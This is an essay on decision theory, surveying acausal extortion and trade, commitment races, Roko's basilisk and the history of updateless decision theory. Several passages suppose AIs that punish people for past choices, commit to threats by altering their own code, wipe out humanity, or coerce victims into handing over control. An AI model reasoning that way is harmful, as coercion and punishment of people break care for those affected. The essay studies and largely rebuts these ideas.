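Let d be the probability that E punishes if A refuses, minus the probability that E punishes if A complies. By complying, A gives up 10 units but avoids an expected loss of 100d, so complying is better when d exceeds 0.1. This threshold is lower than the dependence of 1/3 above which A had reason to help B, because the punishment is ten times what A would give up. It drops further as the threatened harm grows. With a punishment of 1,000 units, a d of just over 0.01 would be enough.

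A CDT agent in A's position never complies, because nothing it does affects E. This protection lasts only while the agent has no way to affect E. If E comes into existence later and can look up what A did, complying causes E to withhold the punishment, so a CDT agent that expects to be punished for refusing will comply.

The hardest requirement to meet is that E must have a reason to punish. By the time E acts, A's choice is settled, and E loses 1 unit by punishing. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki article on the best-known story of this kind, explains the difficulty with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first and knows the source code of Bob, who does not exist yet. If Bob follows CDT, Alice can see from his code that he will not waste resources punishing a past decision, so she ignores him. If he follows a theory like FDT or UDT, he may punish, because Alice's accurate model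 of him works like a copy of his code, and what she does depends on what the copy does.

How accurate the model must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose A complies if and only if it predicts that E would punish a refusal, and that its prediction is right with probability r. If E's policy is to punish, A complies with probability r, and the policy is worth 11r − 1. If E would never punish, A complies only when it is mistaken, and the policy is worth 10 × (1 − r). Punishing is the better policy when r exceeds 11/21, or about 0.52. If A's predictions are no better than a coin toss, punishing is worth 4.5 and bluffing 5. E therefore has a reason to punish only if A can tell a real threat from a bluff well enough. This gives A no reason to make the effort to predict E, whereas in a trade both sides benefit from being easy to predict.

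### Refusal as a policy

If E can foresee that A will refuse, E loses 1 unit on the threat and gains nothing. Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that the obvious equilibrium was to engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail. The LessWrong article also recommends a credible commitment never to give in, because a reputation for refusing deters blackmailers just as a reputation for keeping promises attracts trading partners. An updateless agent would choose such a policy before learning whether anyone had threatened it.

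A can remove E's incentive to threaten without refusing every time. Yudkowsky shows this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Suppose that the second player demands $6 and the first thinks $5 is fair. Yudkowsky would offer the $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the second player expects slightly less than the $5 she could have had from an even split. The first player then expects about $3.33, and the two of them together expect about $1.67 less than they would get from an even split. In the same way, A removes E's incentive if it complies with a probability just under 1/11. Against an extortionist who threatens anyway, this is only slightly better for A than always refusing, because A loses about 92 units on average instead of 100.

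But E can commit itself as well. The table shows what follows from each pair of policies, with A's payoff first.

| | E threatens | E does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| A complies with threats | −10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| A refuses | −100, −1 | 0, 0 |

There are two Nash equilibria. In one, E leaves refusers alone and A refuses. A loses nothing by refusing, and E does best not to threaten an agent that refuses. In the other, E threatens and A complies, and each does best to continue as long as the other does. The payoffs alone therefore do not determine which side gives way.

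Schwarz objects to refusal by considering someone who is already being blackmailed. This person can avoid ruin by paying a very reliable blackmailer $1, once, and is certain never to be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks refusing to pay would be insane. Refusers are seldom blackmailed, but that is irrelevant to this person, who can no longer avoid the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares think paying would be irrational, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

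Derek Parfit reached a similar verdict in 1984. In his example, two people who cannot deceive each other share an island, and one forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. The victim can end this by becoming someone who ignores threats, and Parfit thinks that would be rational. Later, the threatener forgets that the victim has changed and demands a coconut, the victim refuses, and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. A defender of UDT would disagree, as they would about Parfit's hitchhiker.

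An agent can also get the benefits of refusal without leaving CDT. Schwarz suggests a vengeful agent who would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit. If E can be contacted in the ordinary way and A values defiance at more than 90 units, A refuses on causal grounds, and an extortionist who knows this leaves A alone.

### Extortionists who threaten anyway

Refusal deters only an extortionist who can recognise a refuser. Suppose E cannot tell targets apart but believes one in five complies. Threatening each target gains E an expected 11 × 0.2 − 1 = 1.2 units, so E threatens them all and punishes the refusers, whom it would have left alone if it had known they would refuse. A cannot tell E its policy. For an EDT agent, refusing may still help a little, because it is evidence that other targets refuse too, and E loses on average from these threats if fewer than one target in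 eleven complies.

Other extortionists may have committed to their threats before considering how any particular target would respond, or may want to do harm. Suppose A loses 10 units for each threat it complies with and 100 for each it refuses, assuming that the extortionists always carry out their threats. Refusing is then better only if a refuser faces fewer than one tenth as many threats as a complier. If a complier faces 50 threats, it loses 500 units, while a refuser loses 400 if it faces four threats and 600 if it faces six. If extortionists carry out only half their threats, the threshold rises to one fifth.

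Nobody knows this ratio for distant civilisations, and it need not favour refusal. Schwarz points out that how well a decision procedure does depends on the environment. If someone sets out to punish FDT agents and reward CDT agents, an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably call such an environment unfair because it treats agents according to how they reason rather than what they choose, but that would not reduce an FDT agent's losses there.

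### Commitment races

If early commitments influence what others do, each side has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applies this to agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver wins by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. If both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash.

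Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which an agent learns things and makes decisions, which can differ from the order in time. If E makes a commitment before thinking about A, that commitment cannot be a concession to A, even if A lived a billion years earlier. Agents are therefore under pressure to stop thinking early, because further reasoning may reveal another agent's commitment that they will then feel bound to accommodate. Each agent gains by committing while it still knows little, even though they would all benefit from learning more before they commit. Kokotajlo considers this pressure especially strong in acausal bargaining, where others base their decisions on an agent's actual reasoning and bluffing is impossible.

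Kokotajlo answers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans today. People can seldom bind themselves to lifelong revenge, but an AI might do so by altering its own code. An AI's threats may also be easier to believe and harder to retaliate against, and it may care less about its reputation. He is not certain that the problem is big, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

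According to Yudkowsky, only agents who respond foolishly to apparent commitments get into such races. His policy in the ultimatum game is to reject unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness, which leaves the other player nothing to gain by committing earlier. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* disputes that this solves the problem. The policy works if the other side adapts to it. But the agent who adopts it refuses to adapt to the other side's policy, for fear of exploitation, and the other side may have reasoned the same way. Updatelessness does not help, because two agents who each ignore the other's demand are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves.

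E can commit to threatening and A to refusing without either being stupid. Suppose E believes that one target in five complies, so committing to the threat is worth 1.2 units. A believes that only one extortionist in twenty would threaten a refuser. For each extortionist it might face, A then expects to lose 5 units by refusing and 10 by complying, so it commits to refusing. Each policy is the best one given that agent's beliefs, but A loses 100 units and E loses 1. Very capable agents might come to share the same beliefs about each other, but they may have to commit before they are that capable. The post still predicts that smart agents will avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones.

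Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and is less sure than Yudkowsky that there is a good solution even in theory. He does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He finds it plausible that the best agents will just race as cleverly as they can, or mix racing with cooperation. Yudkowsky replied that he too sees a structural problem he cannot resolve, and that he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

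A more optimistic post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an agent can resist acausal influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. This left a more modest claim, that the method could stop a small clash between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

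### Telling a threat from an offer

A policy of accepting trades and refusing threats requires a way to tell them apart. B's policy was to make animals happy if A helped and not otherwise. This can be described as an offer of happy animals or a threat to withhold them, depending on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. If A already expected B to make animals happy, B's condition would look like a threat.

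Parfit proposed that if I say I will do something unless you comply, my statement is a threat if doing it would be worse for both of us, and a warning if it would be worse for you but not for me. By this test, E's policy is a threat, since E loses 1 unit by punishing. B's policy is not, because B saves 10 units by withholding its help.

The test also counts as threats some policies that most people would consider reasonable. Suppose A rejects any offer below $5 in the ultimatum game. If the other player offers $4, the rejection costs A $4 and the other player $6, so A's insistence on an even split is a threat. If the other player has a policy of ignoring all threats, she offers $4 and neither gets anything. Even the announcement "I ignore all threats" has the form of a threat, because carrying it out can hurt both sides.

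Warnings raise a different problem. Suppose that E runs a project that earns it 1 unit but happens to make animals suffer, which loses A 100 units. E would stop if A gave it 10 units. This deal benefits both, and refusing it would leave A 90 units worse off. But if A is known to accept such deals, other civilisations have a reason to take up projects that A will hate. To A, the genuine project and the extortion look almost identical. In both cases animals suffer unless A gives up 10 units, and the only difference is whether E gains or loses 1 unit by causing the harm.

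One natural baseline is what E would do if it had no hope of influencing A. By this standard, the project is extortion if E took it up to get something in return for stopping, but not if E would have run it anyway. The philosopher David Gauthier similarly held that the starting point for bargaining must not include harm that one party does to another, unless the first party must do it to avoid becoming worse off. That rules out E's punishment. To apply either standard, A would need to know E's motives, but it has only a rough idea of what E values.

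Yudkowsky singles out one tactic that may be easier to recognise, which is to threaten to bring about the opposite of whatever the target wants. E, for example, has no reason to make animals suffer except that A hates it. Yudkowsky thinks sane agents should strongly oppose anyone who does this, but not do the same in return, because nobody should want to live in a world where such tactics are common.

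Agents that want to punish only bullies can still fight over which baseline defines bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit early to punishing bullying heavily. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand beyond the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war. If A and B had made such commitments in the earlier example where B was richer, each would have regarded the other as the bully over a difference of 2⅔ units.

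### Making threats less damaging

Some proposals accept that commitments will sometimes clash and aim to reduce the harm when they do. One is for A to adopt a surrogate goal, a substitute for the thing it cares about. A might resolve to treat building blue cubes as if it were as bad as 100 units of animal suffering, and to comply or refuse exactly as it would have under the original threat. E can then threaten to build cubes instead. If A complies, E gets its 10 units as before. If A refuses, E spends 1 unit on cubes, and no animal suffers.

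Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement when it leaves every party at least as well off as they would have been without it, however the bargaining turns out. E loses nothing as long as A complies as often as before, but this is hard to guarantee because A is no longer really afraid. E will go back to threatening animals if it suspects that A will refuse more readily. Without contact, E would also have to guess that A had chosen cubes.

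The policy of capping a partner's gain, described earlier for A and B, also makes conflict less harmful without rewarding greedy demands. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes a problem with such methods. An AI called Clippy expects a second AI, Friendly, to back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to a procedure that makes disagreement less harmful, Friendly has less to fear and may demand more, so Clippy refuses the procedure. Friendly could promise not to demand more than it would have done without the procedure. But Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose, which is harder than checking most promises.

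### Roko's basilisk

People debated this publicly years before most of the work on commitment races. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko published an argument that drew on two of Yudkowsky's ideas. One was timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. The other was coherent extrapolated volition, an informal proposal that an advanced AI should do roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

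Roko reasoned that an AI with this goal would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore have a policy of punishing people who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who expected this punishment would have given more. Roko thought the AI would particularly target those who had considered the argument, since they could better model the AI. The idea is called a "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it is supposedly dangerous.

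*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko concluded nobody should build an AI with this goal, though many later accounts present his argument as an appeal for money. When another user remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the developers' gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted the AI to have a different goal, one that would prevent it from punishing people who worked to reduce the risks. According to IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, he later regretted the post.

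Roko had mentioned that the idea had given one person at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, terrible nightmares. In an angry comment, which the LessWrong article reproduces, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him not to think in too much detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because that would give them a motive to do it. He said he was banning the post so that it would not cause nightmares or supply such a motive, although he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try imagining the blackmail knew enough to do so in the necessary detail. He then deleted the post and its discussion and banned the topic from the site for several years.

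LessWrong's other users promptly rejected the argument, but the ban drew attention to it. Other websites spread it, along with the mistaken belief that LessWrong's users accepted it, and the users could not easily correct this on their own forum. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

Yudkowsky later gave his reasons on Reddit. He called his outburst very foolish and said he had never believed that Roko was right. He was shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would get people tortured, had immediately published it. Yudkowsky deleted the post because he feared that some unknown variant might work, and because reading it could do nobody any good. His 2010 comment sounds more alarmed, since in it he treats a motive for real blackmail as something to guard against. But he also doubted there that any human knew enough, so the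 two accounts are compatible.

Most people who have written about the argument in detail think it fails, for several reasons. Once the AI exists, punishing people for past decisions uses resources and cannot make the AI exist any earlier, so an AI that follows CDT would not do it. If the AI follows some other theory, the threat still requires a target whose beliefs depend on what the AI would really do, and Yudkowsky thought that no human knew enough for this. A person's fear of an imagined AI would be the same whether or not the real one punished anybody, so the AI would gain nothing by punishing, just as E gained nothing by carrying out threats against a target that could not tell them from bluffs.

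One commenter on Raemon's post asked why the AI would not punish people anyway, if doing so made cooperation even slightly more likely. Punishment would not make cooperation more likely, because people in the past formed their beliefs without access to the AI's actual policy, so those beliefs do not vary with it.

Yudkowsky also rejected Roko's premise about the AI's goal, because torture and blackmail are contrary to the human values the AI was supposed to serve. According to the LessWrong article, nobody has shown that an agent following a theory like UDT would give in to blackmail. If it did, that would be a reason to doubt that the theory was the right one. The article adds that nobody has proved that such an agent would refuse, either, since decision theorists have no formal definition of an equilibrium without blackmail.

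The idea has nonetheless distressed some readers. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* was written for them. Its author, Raemon, has found that further explanation rarely helps, because they then worry that they have missed some exception. He thinks many are in a loop of anxiety that trying to settle the question makes worse. He suggests turning to another interesting subject, going outside, getting enough sleep and exercise, and talking to a friend in person. For worry that persists or intrudes, he recommends a therapist, or a psychiatrist who can check for anxiety or depression. He calls these suggestions first guesses. He says he knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and are not worried about extortion.

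### Threats between advanced AIs

The argument from human ignorance does not apply to agents who can model each other well, as Dai pointed out in a comment on Raemon's post. He agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably does not work, but he is "pretty worried" about what happens after people have built advanced AI, whether or not it shares their values. Such an AI might be able to predict a distant extortionist accurately enough to give the extortionist a reason to carry out its threats.

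In a discussion of commitment races, Dai told Kokotajlo that he doubts such AIs will be good at resisting threats if they learn from humans or defer to them, because he thinks humans are bad at it. Many people obey empty threats of hell, governments quite often negotiate with terrorists, and the heroes of popular films give in to villains. Kokotajlo was more hopeful. He said that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He expects AIs to create and enforce their own norms, and to do so better than humans have.

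Dai answered that human exploiters face limits that superintelligent ones might not. Humans have to keep their victims alive and fairly content to profit from their labour, and watching for rebellion takes resources. An extortionist could avoid these limits if it could make its victims build an AI that served it and then hand over control. Kokotajlo agreed that the difference was worth studying. His comparison with governments fits causal threats better than acausal ones, since no police force could reach a civilisation like E, and only the policies of its potential targets could deter it.

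Dai believes that fully understanding acausal extortion requires solving philosophical problems that people will probably not solve soon without help from superintelligent AI. This is one reason he wants AIs whose philosophical competence grows along with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' philosophical mistakes instead of deferring to them.

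## How the ideas were found and what philosophy contributed

Philosophers, economists and programmers arrived at the ideas of acausal trade and acausal extortion over about forty years, while working on other problems.

### From Newcomb's problem to superrationality

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem of the two boxes. Nozick published it in 1969 because it set two accepted principles of choice against each other. One is to take an act that does better whatever the facts are, and the other is to take the act with the highest expected payoff. Philosophers spent the next decade or so developing this conflict into rival theories. Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* traces EDT to Richard Jeffrey in 1965 and the first causal theories to work published between 1978 and 1981.

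Brian Skyrms gave an early version of the smoking lesion in 1980, in a book about the laws of nature. *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice, quotes the passage. Skyrms imagines a lesion that hardens the arteries and also makes people eat more cholesterol, and eating more cholesterol slows the damage. He thinks a rational person who believed this would accept an offer of Eggs Benedict.

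Lewis, a two-boxer, argued in 1979 that prisoner's dilemmas are common and have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. He was answering some people who dismissed the problem as too outlandish to teach anything. In his argument, the other prisoner takes the predictor's place, and she can do so merely by reasoning in a similar way to the first. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, who has nothing at stake, she has payoffs of her own.

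Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wanted to know whether selfish but rational people could cooperate with no prospect of meeting again. He introduced superrationality in a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, later reprinted in his book *Metamagical Themas*. He asked twenty friends to choose once between cooperating and defecting, and scored each of them against the other nineteen with the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 used earlier for the near-copy. He had picked them for their clear thinking, but fourteen defected and six cooperated, so people who reason alike do not reliably act alike. Each defector scored 6 × 5 + 13 × 1 = 43 and each cooperator 5 × 3 = 15. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have scored 57.

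### What economists found separately

In 1984, the economist Preston McAfee, who was studying how computability limits economic decisions, described programs that cooperate with their own copies. J. V. Howard published a similar result in 1988, and Tennenholtz's theory of program equilibrium followed in 2004. None of them had to take a side on Newcomb's problem, because a program that reads another's code is causally influenced by it in the ordinary way.

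Economists also came across the conflict between policies and acts. In 1997 Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who were studying players with imperfect memories, published the problem of the absent-minded driver. She has two identical junctions ahead and cannot remember whether she has passed one. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If she drives on with probability c at each junction, she expects

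4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

This is greatest when c is 2/3. But someone with that policy always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, so on arriving at a junction she should think it is the first with probability 3/5. She now expects

3/5 × (4c − 3c²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3c).

On this calculation, keeping c at 2/3 gives 1.6, while lowering it to 1/3 gives 1.8. Her best policy no longer looks best, even though she has learned nothing she did not foresee. Other game theorists reject the second calculation because it assumes that changing c now also changes what she does at the other junction.

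### Dai's route to updateless decision theory

Dai describes his path in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He became interested in science at about 10 and in the philosophy of science at about 15. At about 20 he turned to Bayesian probability and the universal prior, which halves a possible world's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that generates it. Together they seemed to him an elegant solution to the philosophy of science, except for some puzzles about copying and forgetting. At about 25 he took up decision theory, partly to find out where probabilities come from and partly because it might matter for AI. He reached metaphilosophy ten years later.

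Dai wrote in the comments on his *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) that when he started in 1997, he had no interest in AI and was wondering how people would handle probabilities once someone could copy their minds. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a message from September 1997 called "copying related probability question". In January 1998 he announced the everything-list, a mailing list where people discussed theories in which all possible universes exist.

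A standard puzzle shows how such questions can lead away from Bayesian updating. Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory in between. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. Suppose that at each waking she can buy, for c dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. A policy of buying has an expected value of

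½ × (−c) + ½ × 2(1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c,

so she should buy when c is below 2/3. If the experimenters instead settle the bet only once, however often she wakes, the value is ½ − c and she should buy below 1/2. She can choose well in either case without deciding which probability is correct. Dai later wrote, in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that anthropic reasoning, meaning reasoning about one's own place among possible observers, was what first set him thinking in an updateless direction. Stuart Armstrong developed the same approach in *Anthropic decision theory*, which he describes as simply the anthropic version of UDT.

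Dai's message titles show the direction he took. He posted "no need for anthropic reasoning" in February 2001 and "a framework for multiverse decision theory" in August 2002, and he later called a March 2006 message "a 2006 proto-UDT". Dai thinks that in a July 2002 mailing-list discussion, Hal Finney came close to some of the ideas behind Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher tried to explain how choice and ethics fit into a deterministic physical world. He argued that an agent can have reason to act for the sake of something she does not cause, and he based an ethical system, which became known as "acausal subjunctive morality", on noncausal links between similar agents.

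In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted the counterfactual mugging problem on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had started the month before. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general theory that recommended paying. Another user had an idea for one but couldn't put it in a useful form after four hours of trying, and said he would keep at it.

Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* that August. He said there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing his own theory soon, so he had combined ideas from the forum with a few of his own. He asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI with access to its own source code, and to work out what would follow from each output the code might give. He suggested that such an algorithm should by default take account of every mathematical structure, in case they all exist physically, as Tegmark had proposed. The theory relied on a "mathematical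 intuition subroutine" that nobody knew how to write, and on a way of translating human preferences into preferences about programs, which nobody had found.

Six days later Yudkowsky posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, after Dai asked why he had not mentioned earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty. A full paper followed in 2010. Yudkowsky's practical aim was to find a decision theory that a self-modifying AI would have no reason to replace.

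UDT did not settle whether two different agents would cooperate. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai imagined two people who each design an AI, knowing that the AIs will play the prisoner's dilemma once without seeing each other's code. If the designers would themselves defect, it seems they should program their AIs to defect too, as an exception to the general theory. Dai found this confusing, and later called the behaviour of UDT agents in games with several players an open problem.

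### The first trades and threats

Nesov had already suggested trade between possible worlds in comments on a post that Dai published on 7 June 2009. In his example, chance decides which of two agents comes to exist. Each could produce either 10 units of what it values or 30 units of what the other would have valued. Before chance decides, the expected amount for each set of values is 5 units if each agent would serve itself and 15 if each would serve the other. Nesov called this a counterfactual trade, because the partner exists only in a world that did not come about.

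One commenter replied that an agent cannot produce anything of value to a partner who is not there. Nesov answered that people care about worlds that do not contain them. For example, nobody would accept a penny a day for life if it meant that everyone else would be tortured forever after she died.

Dai thought the idea had radical implications. If it was right, all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents, in all possible worlds, should adopt a single set of preferences as a compromise. He saw that they would need a rule for setting the weights in this compromise, and asked whether the rule had to be so fair or obvious that everyone could agree to it without discussion.

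Nesov also applied the idea to AI. He suggested that an AI that wanted only paperclips might wipe out humanity and then restore it, if there had been a reasonable chance that people would instead build a friendly AI, which would have made some paperclips in return. Another user objected that human values are a tiny fraction of all possible values. Nesov replied that the trade depends on how likely people were to build an AI with those values, so efforts to build one would earn humanity its share. He partly credited Rolf Nelson, who had proposed a way of deterring a hostile AI. Since deterrence normally relies on a threat, the idea of acausal threats may be as old as the idea of acausal trade.

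The terms "acausal trade" and "acausal blackmail" were in use by 2010, when Yudkowsky contrasted them. Roko's post in July of that year made acausal blackmail notorious. Joshua Fox wrote the LessWrong wiki's entry on acausal trade in March 2012. Oesterheld's 2017 contribution began with the question of how altruists should act if distant agents reason as they do. His answer combined Hofstadter's superrationality with the idea of a multiverse.

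### Reasoning without feedback

Much of this work was done without experiments, and some people think philosophy done this way cannot be trusted. In an exchange on LessWrong, a critic suggested to Dai that people learn heuristics in fields where feedback corrects their mistakes, then apply them to questions about the mind, though many do not carry over. If that is how philosophy works, errors will grow as people apply a heuristic further from the area where it was tested.

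Dai replied that this did not match his experience. In college he became interested in Bayesian probability, the universal prior, Tegmark's multiverse and anthropic reasoning, which led him to think about decision theory and the ideas behind UDT. He could not see which tested heuristics he had been applying. One might have been to try computer science on philosophical problems, he said, but a heuristic that coarse does not explain how anyone reasons in detail.

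The critic offered the Dutch book as an example of one that does. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not, so she spends $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1. The idea comes from sports betting, and Bayesians use it to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. Dai's starting point therefore owed something to sports betting, where mistakes cost money.

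Dai's case shows that someone can reason productively with little practical feedback. But the critic had predicted that such reasoning would contain large errors, and his case counts against that prediction only if UDT is roughly right. Nobody has shown that it is, and Dai no longer fully endorses it.

Test problems can help correct a theory by exposing where it fails by its own standard. In February 2010 Dai fixed a fault in his first version of UDT with an example in which an agent has been copied. One copy receives the number 1 and the other the number 2, and each must choose A or B. Each gets $10 if they choose differently, and neither gets anything if they choose the same. The first version picked the best output for each number separately, and A and B look equally good for both, so nothing ensured that the copies would choose differently. The revised version picks a whole policy, such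 as A for 1 and B for 2, so each copy gets $10. Test problems like this cannot settle whether the standard itself is correct, since people who reject UDT regard paying in counterfactual mugging as a mistake.

A second critic, writing under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, wanted something stronger, arguing that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning and that even physicists need particle accelerators to keep their theories in touch with reality. The critic expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify and who had done it successfully. The critic described becoming less confused about practical decisions and personal values, but gave no example of anyone solving a philosophical problem this way.

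### Dividing the credit

The ideas draw on four kinds of work.

| Contribution | Main sources | What would be missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought experiments and arguments about rational choice | Nozick, Lewis, Hofstadter, Drescher, Nesov | A reason to help someone whom one cannot affect |
| Theorems about proof, programs and bargaining | Löb, Nash, McAfee, Howard, Tennenholtz | Proof that mutual prediction can end in cooperation, and rules for setting terms |
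| Theories of a very large universe | Tegmark and other cosmologists | Partners |
| Interest in programs that someone can copy or read | Drescher, Dai, Yudkowsky | The idea of choosing the output of a procedure, and much of the motive |

Game theorists and logicians did not need philosophy to prove their results, and some of them finished before LessWrong existed. But their theorems describe players who can read each other's code, and a causal decision theorist can accept all of them. Cosmology adds only that there are a great many agents who have no contact with each other. Acausal trade also requires the claim that a choice can matter where it has no causal effect. The argument for that claim is philosophical in Dai's sense, because there is no established method for settling it.

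A commenter on *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* denied that philosophy had contributed anything useful. The commenter argued that an engineer who wires two robot arms to one controller uses a single variable for what both arms do, and that nothing changes if she replaces the controller with two identical ones. Only philosophers, the commenter said, find Newcomb's problem puzzling, because their notion of causation is oversimplified. Dai asked whether the commenter would also dismiss Aristotle's work on logic and von Neumann and Morgenstern's on decision theory. The commenter answered that philosophy seems useful only when it builds high-level concepts out of lower-level ones.

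The engineer's method works well for two arms with one owner, but two civilisations have different goals, and nobody designed them to act together. Causal and functional decision theorists disagree about whether one civilisation should treat both choices as a single variable, so the method cannot settle that question.

Philosophy was needed, but professional philosophers did only part of it. They supplied most of the early theory and reached the idea of choosing policies before Dai did. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, David Gauthier recommended something similar in 1994, and Frank Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne applied it to an infinite decision problem in 2004. Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure like Dai's in 2010. But Newcomb was a physicist, and the people who developed UDT and timeless decision theory mostly worked outside universities, with backgrounds in programming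 and AI.

Academic philosophers have been slow to take up their work. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and recommended accepting it with major revisions. The editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after an earlier round of revisions. Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong, but he treats that as separate from the paper's difficulty in finding an academic audience. Dai sees the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers as a sign that people often cannot recognise good philosophy, though a two-boxer could say the same about the popularity of UDT on LessWrong.

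### Discovery or invention

Dai wrote of the "discovery" of acausal extortion and trade, although nobody has confirmed an instance of either. Whether "discovery" is the right word depends on what was supposedly found.

Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate. Given the payoffs, evidential decision theory implies that someone in A's position has reason to help B when the dependence exceeds 1/3. These results would hold even if no two civilisations had ever traded. They are discoveries in the way that mathematical theorems are, although people invented the programs and theories they describe.

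Discovering that distant agents actually trade or make threats would be quite different from discovering the idea. In 1949 Kurt Gödel found a solution to Einstein's equations in which a traveller could return to her own past. He showed that general relativity permits such a universe, but he did not show that time travel happens. Physicists could check whether our universe resembles his, and it does not appear to. The case for acausal trade is weaker, because the theories of rational choice that permit it are disputed, while general relativity has passed many tests. Neither side could observe a completed trade, either.

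The claim that agents would be right to trade in this way falls between these. When people reach the same idea independently, others sometimes take this as a sign that it was discovered, since inventors who work apart usually produce different things. This happened a fair amount here. Some philosophers proposed choosing policies, and by 2007 Joshua Von Korff had devised a procedure by which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion, as FDT agents do. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran described it on a blog two years before LessWrong took up the subject.

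But several philosophers also arrived at versions of causal decision theory at about the same time, and the two camps cannot both be right about Newcomb's problem. The convergence does suggest that the problems have few plausible solutions, so capable people who start from the same cases and similar intuitions tend to find the same ones.

Dai takes seriously the possibility that there are no facts about which decision theory is correct. If so, UDT is an invention that some agents will find useful and others will not, though the theorems about programs would still be discoveries. If there are such facts, Nesov and the others may have discovered one in 2009, but they would have no agreed way to show it.

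## The argument that a powerful civilisation must be able to do philosophy

Dai used the discovery of acausal extortion and trade to support a much broader claim about power. His argument can be stated as three premises and a conclusion.

1. There is an activity, "doing philosophy", that can discover truths of many kinds.
2. No civilisation becomes truly powerful without being able to do it.
3. No civilisation becomes truly powerful unless the results generally motivate it.
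4. So every truly powerful civilisation is able to do philosophy and tends to act on what it finds.

The conclusion only combines premises 2 and 3, so the argument depends on the evidence for those premises. That evidence consists of logic, science and the ideas of acausal extortion and trade.

In the discussion under *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference*, Buhler replied that Dai was assuming both that there is a moral truth and that someone could find it, because a civilisation's power affects neither. But Buhler also said that Dai had somewhat changed Buhler's mind, as he had not seriously considered that competition might favour agents who follow the moral truth. The premises about power do not need a moral truth, however. They could hold even if philosophy found only truths about logic, scientific method and rational choice.

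Dai did not define "truly powerful". The passage he quoted from his earlier essay is about species that build intergalactic civilisations, but his historical evidence is about which society came to dominate one planet.

### Helpful, necessary or never finished

As Dai worded it, premise 2 is that no civilisation can become powerful without philosophy. A weaker version is that philosophy only makes a civilisation more likely to become powerful. One could also hold that a civilisation must continue to do philosophy after it has science, because its power depends partly on questions that science has no method for answering.

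Philosophy could greatly help a civilisation become powerful without being necessary. Suppose that 30% of civilisations with philosophy become powerful, and only 10% of those without it. If one civilisation in five does philosophy, then 6% of all civilisations do philosophy and become powerful, while 8% become powerful without it. Most powerful civilisations would then have no philosophy, even though philosophy triples a civilisation's chances of becoming powerful.

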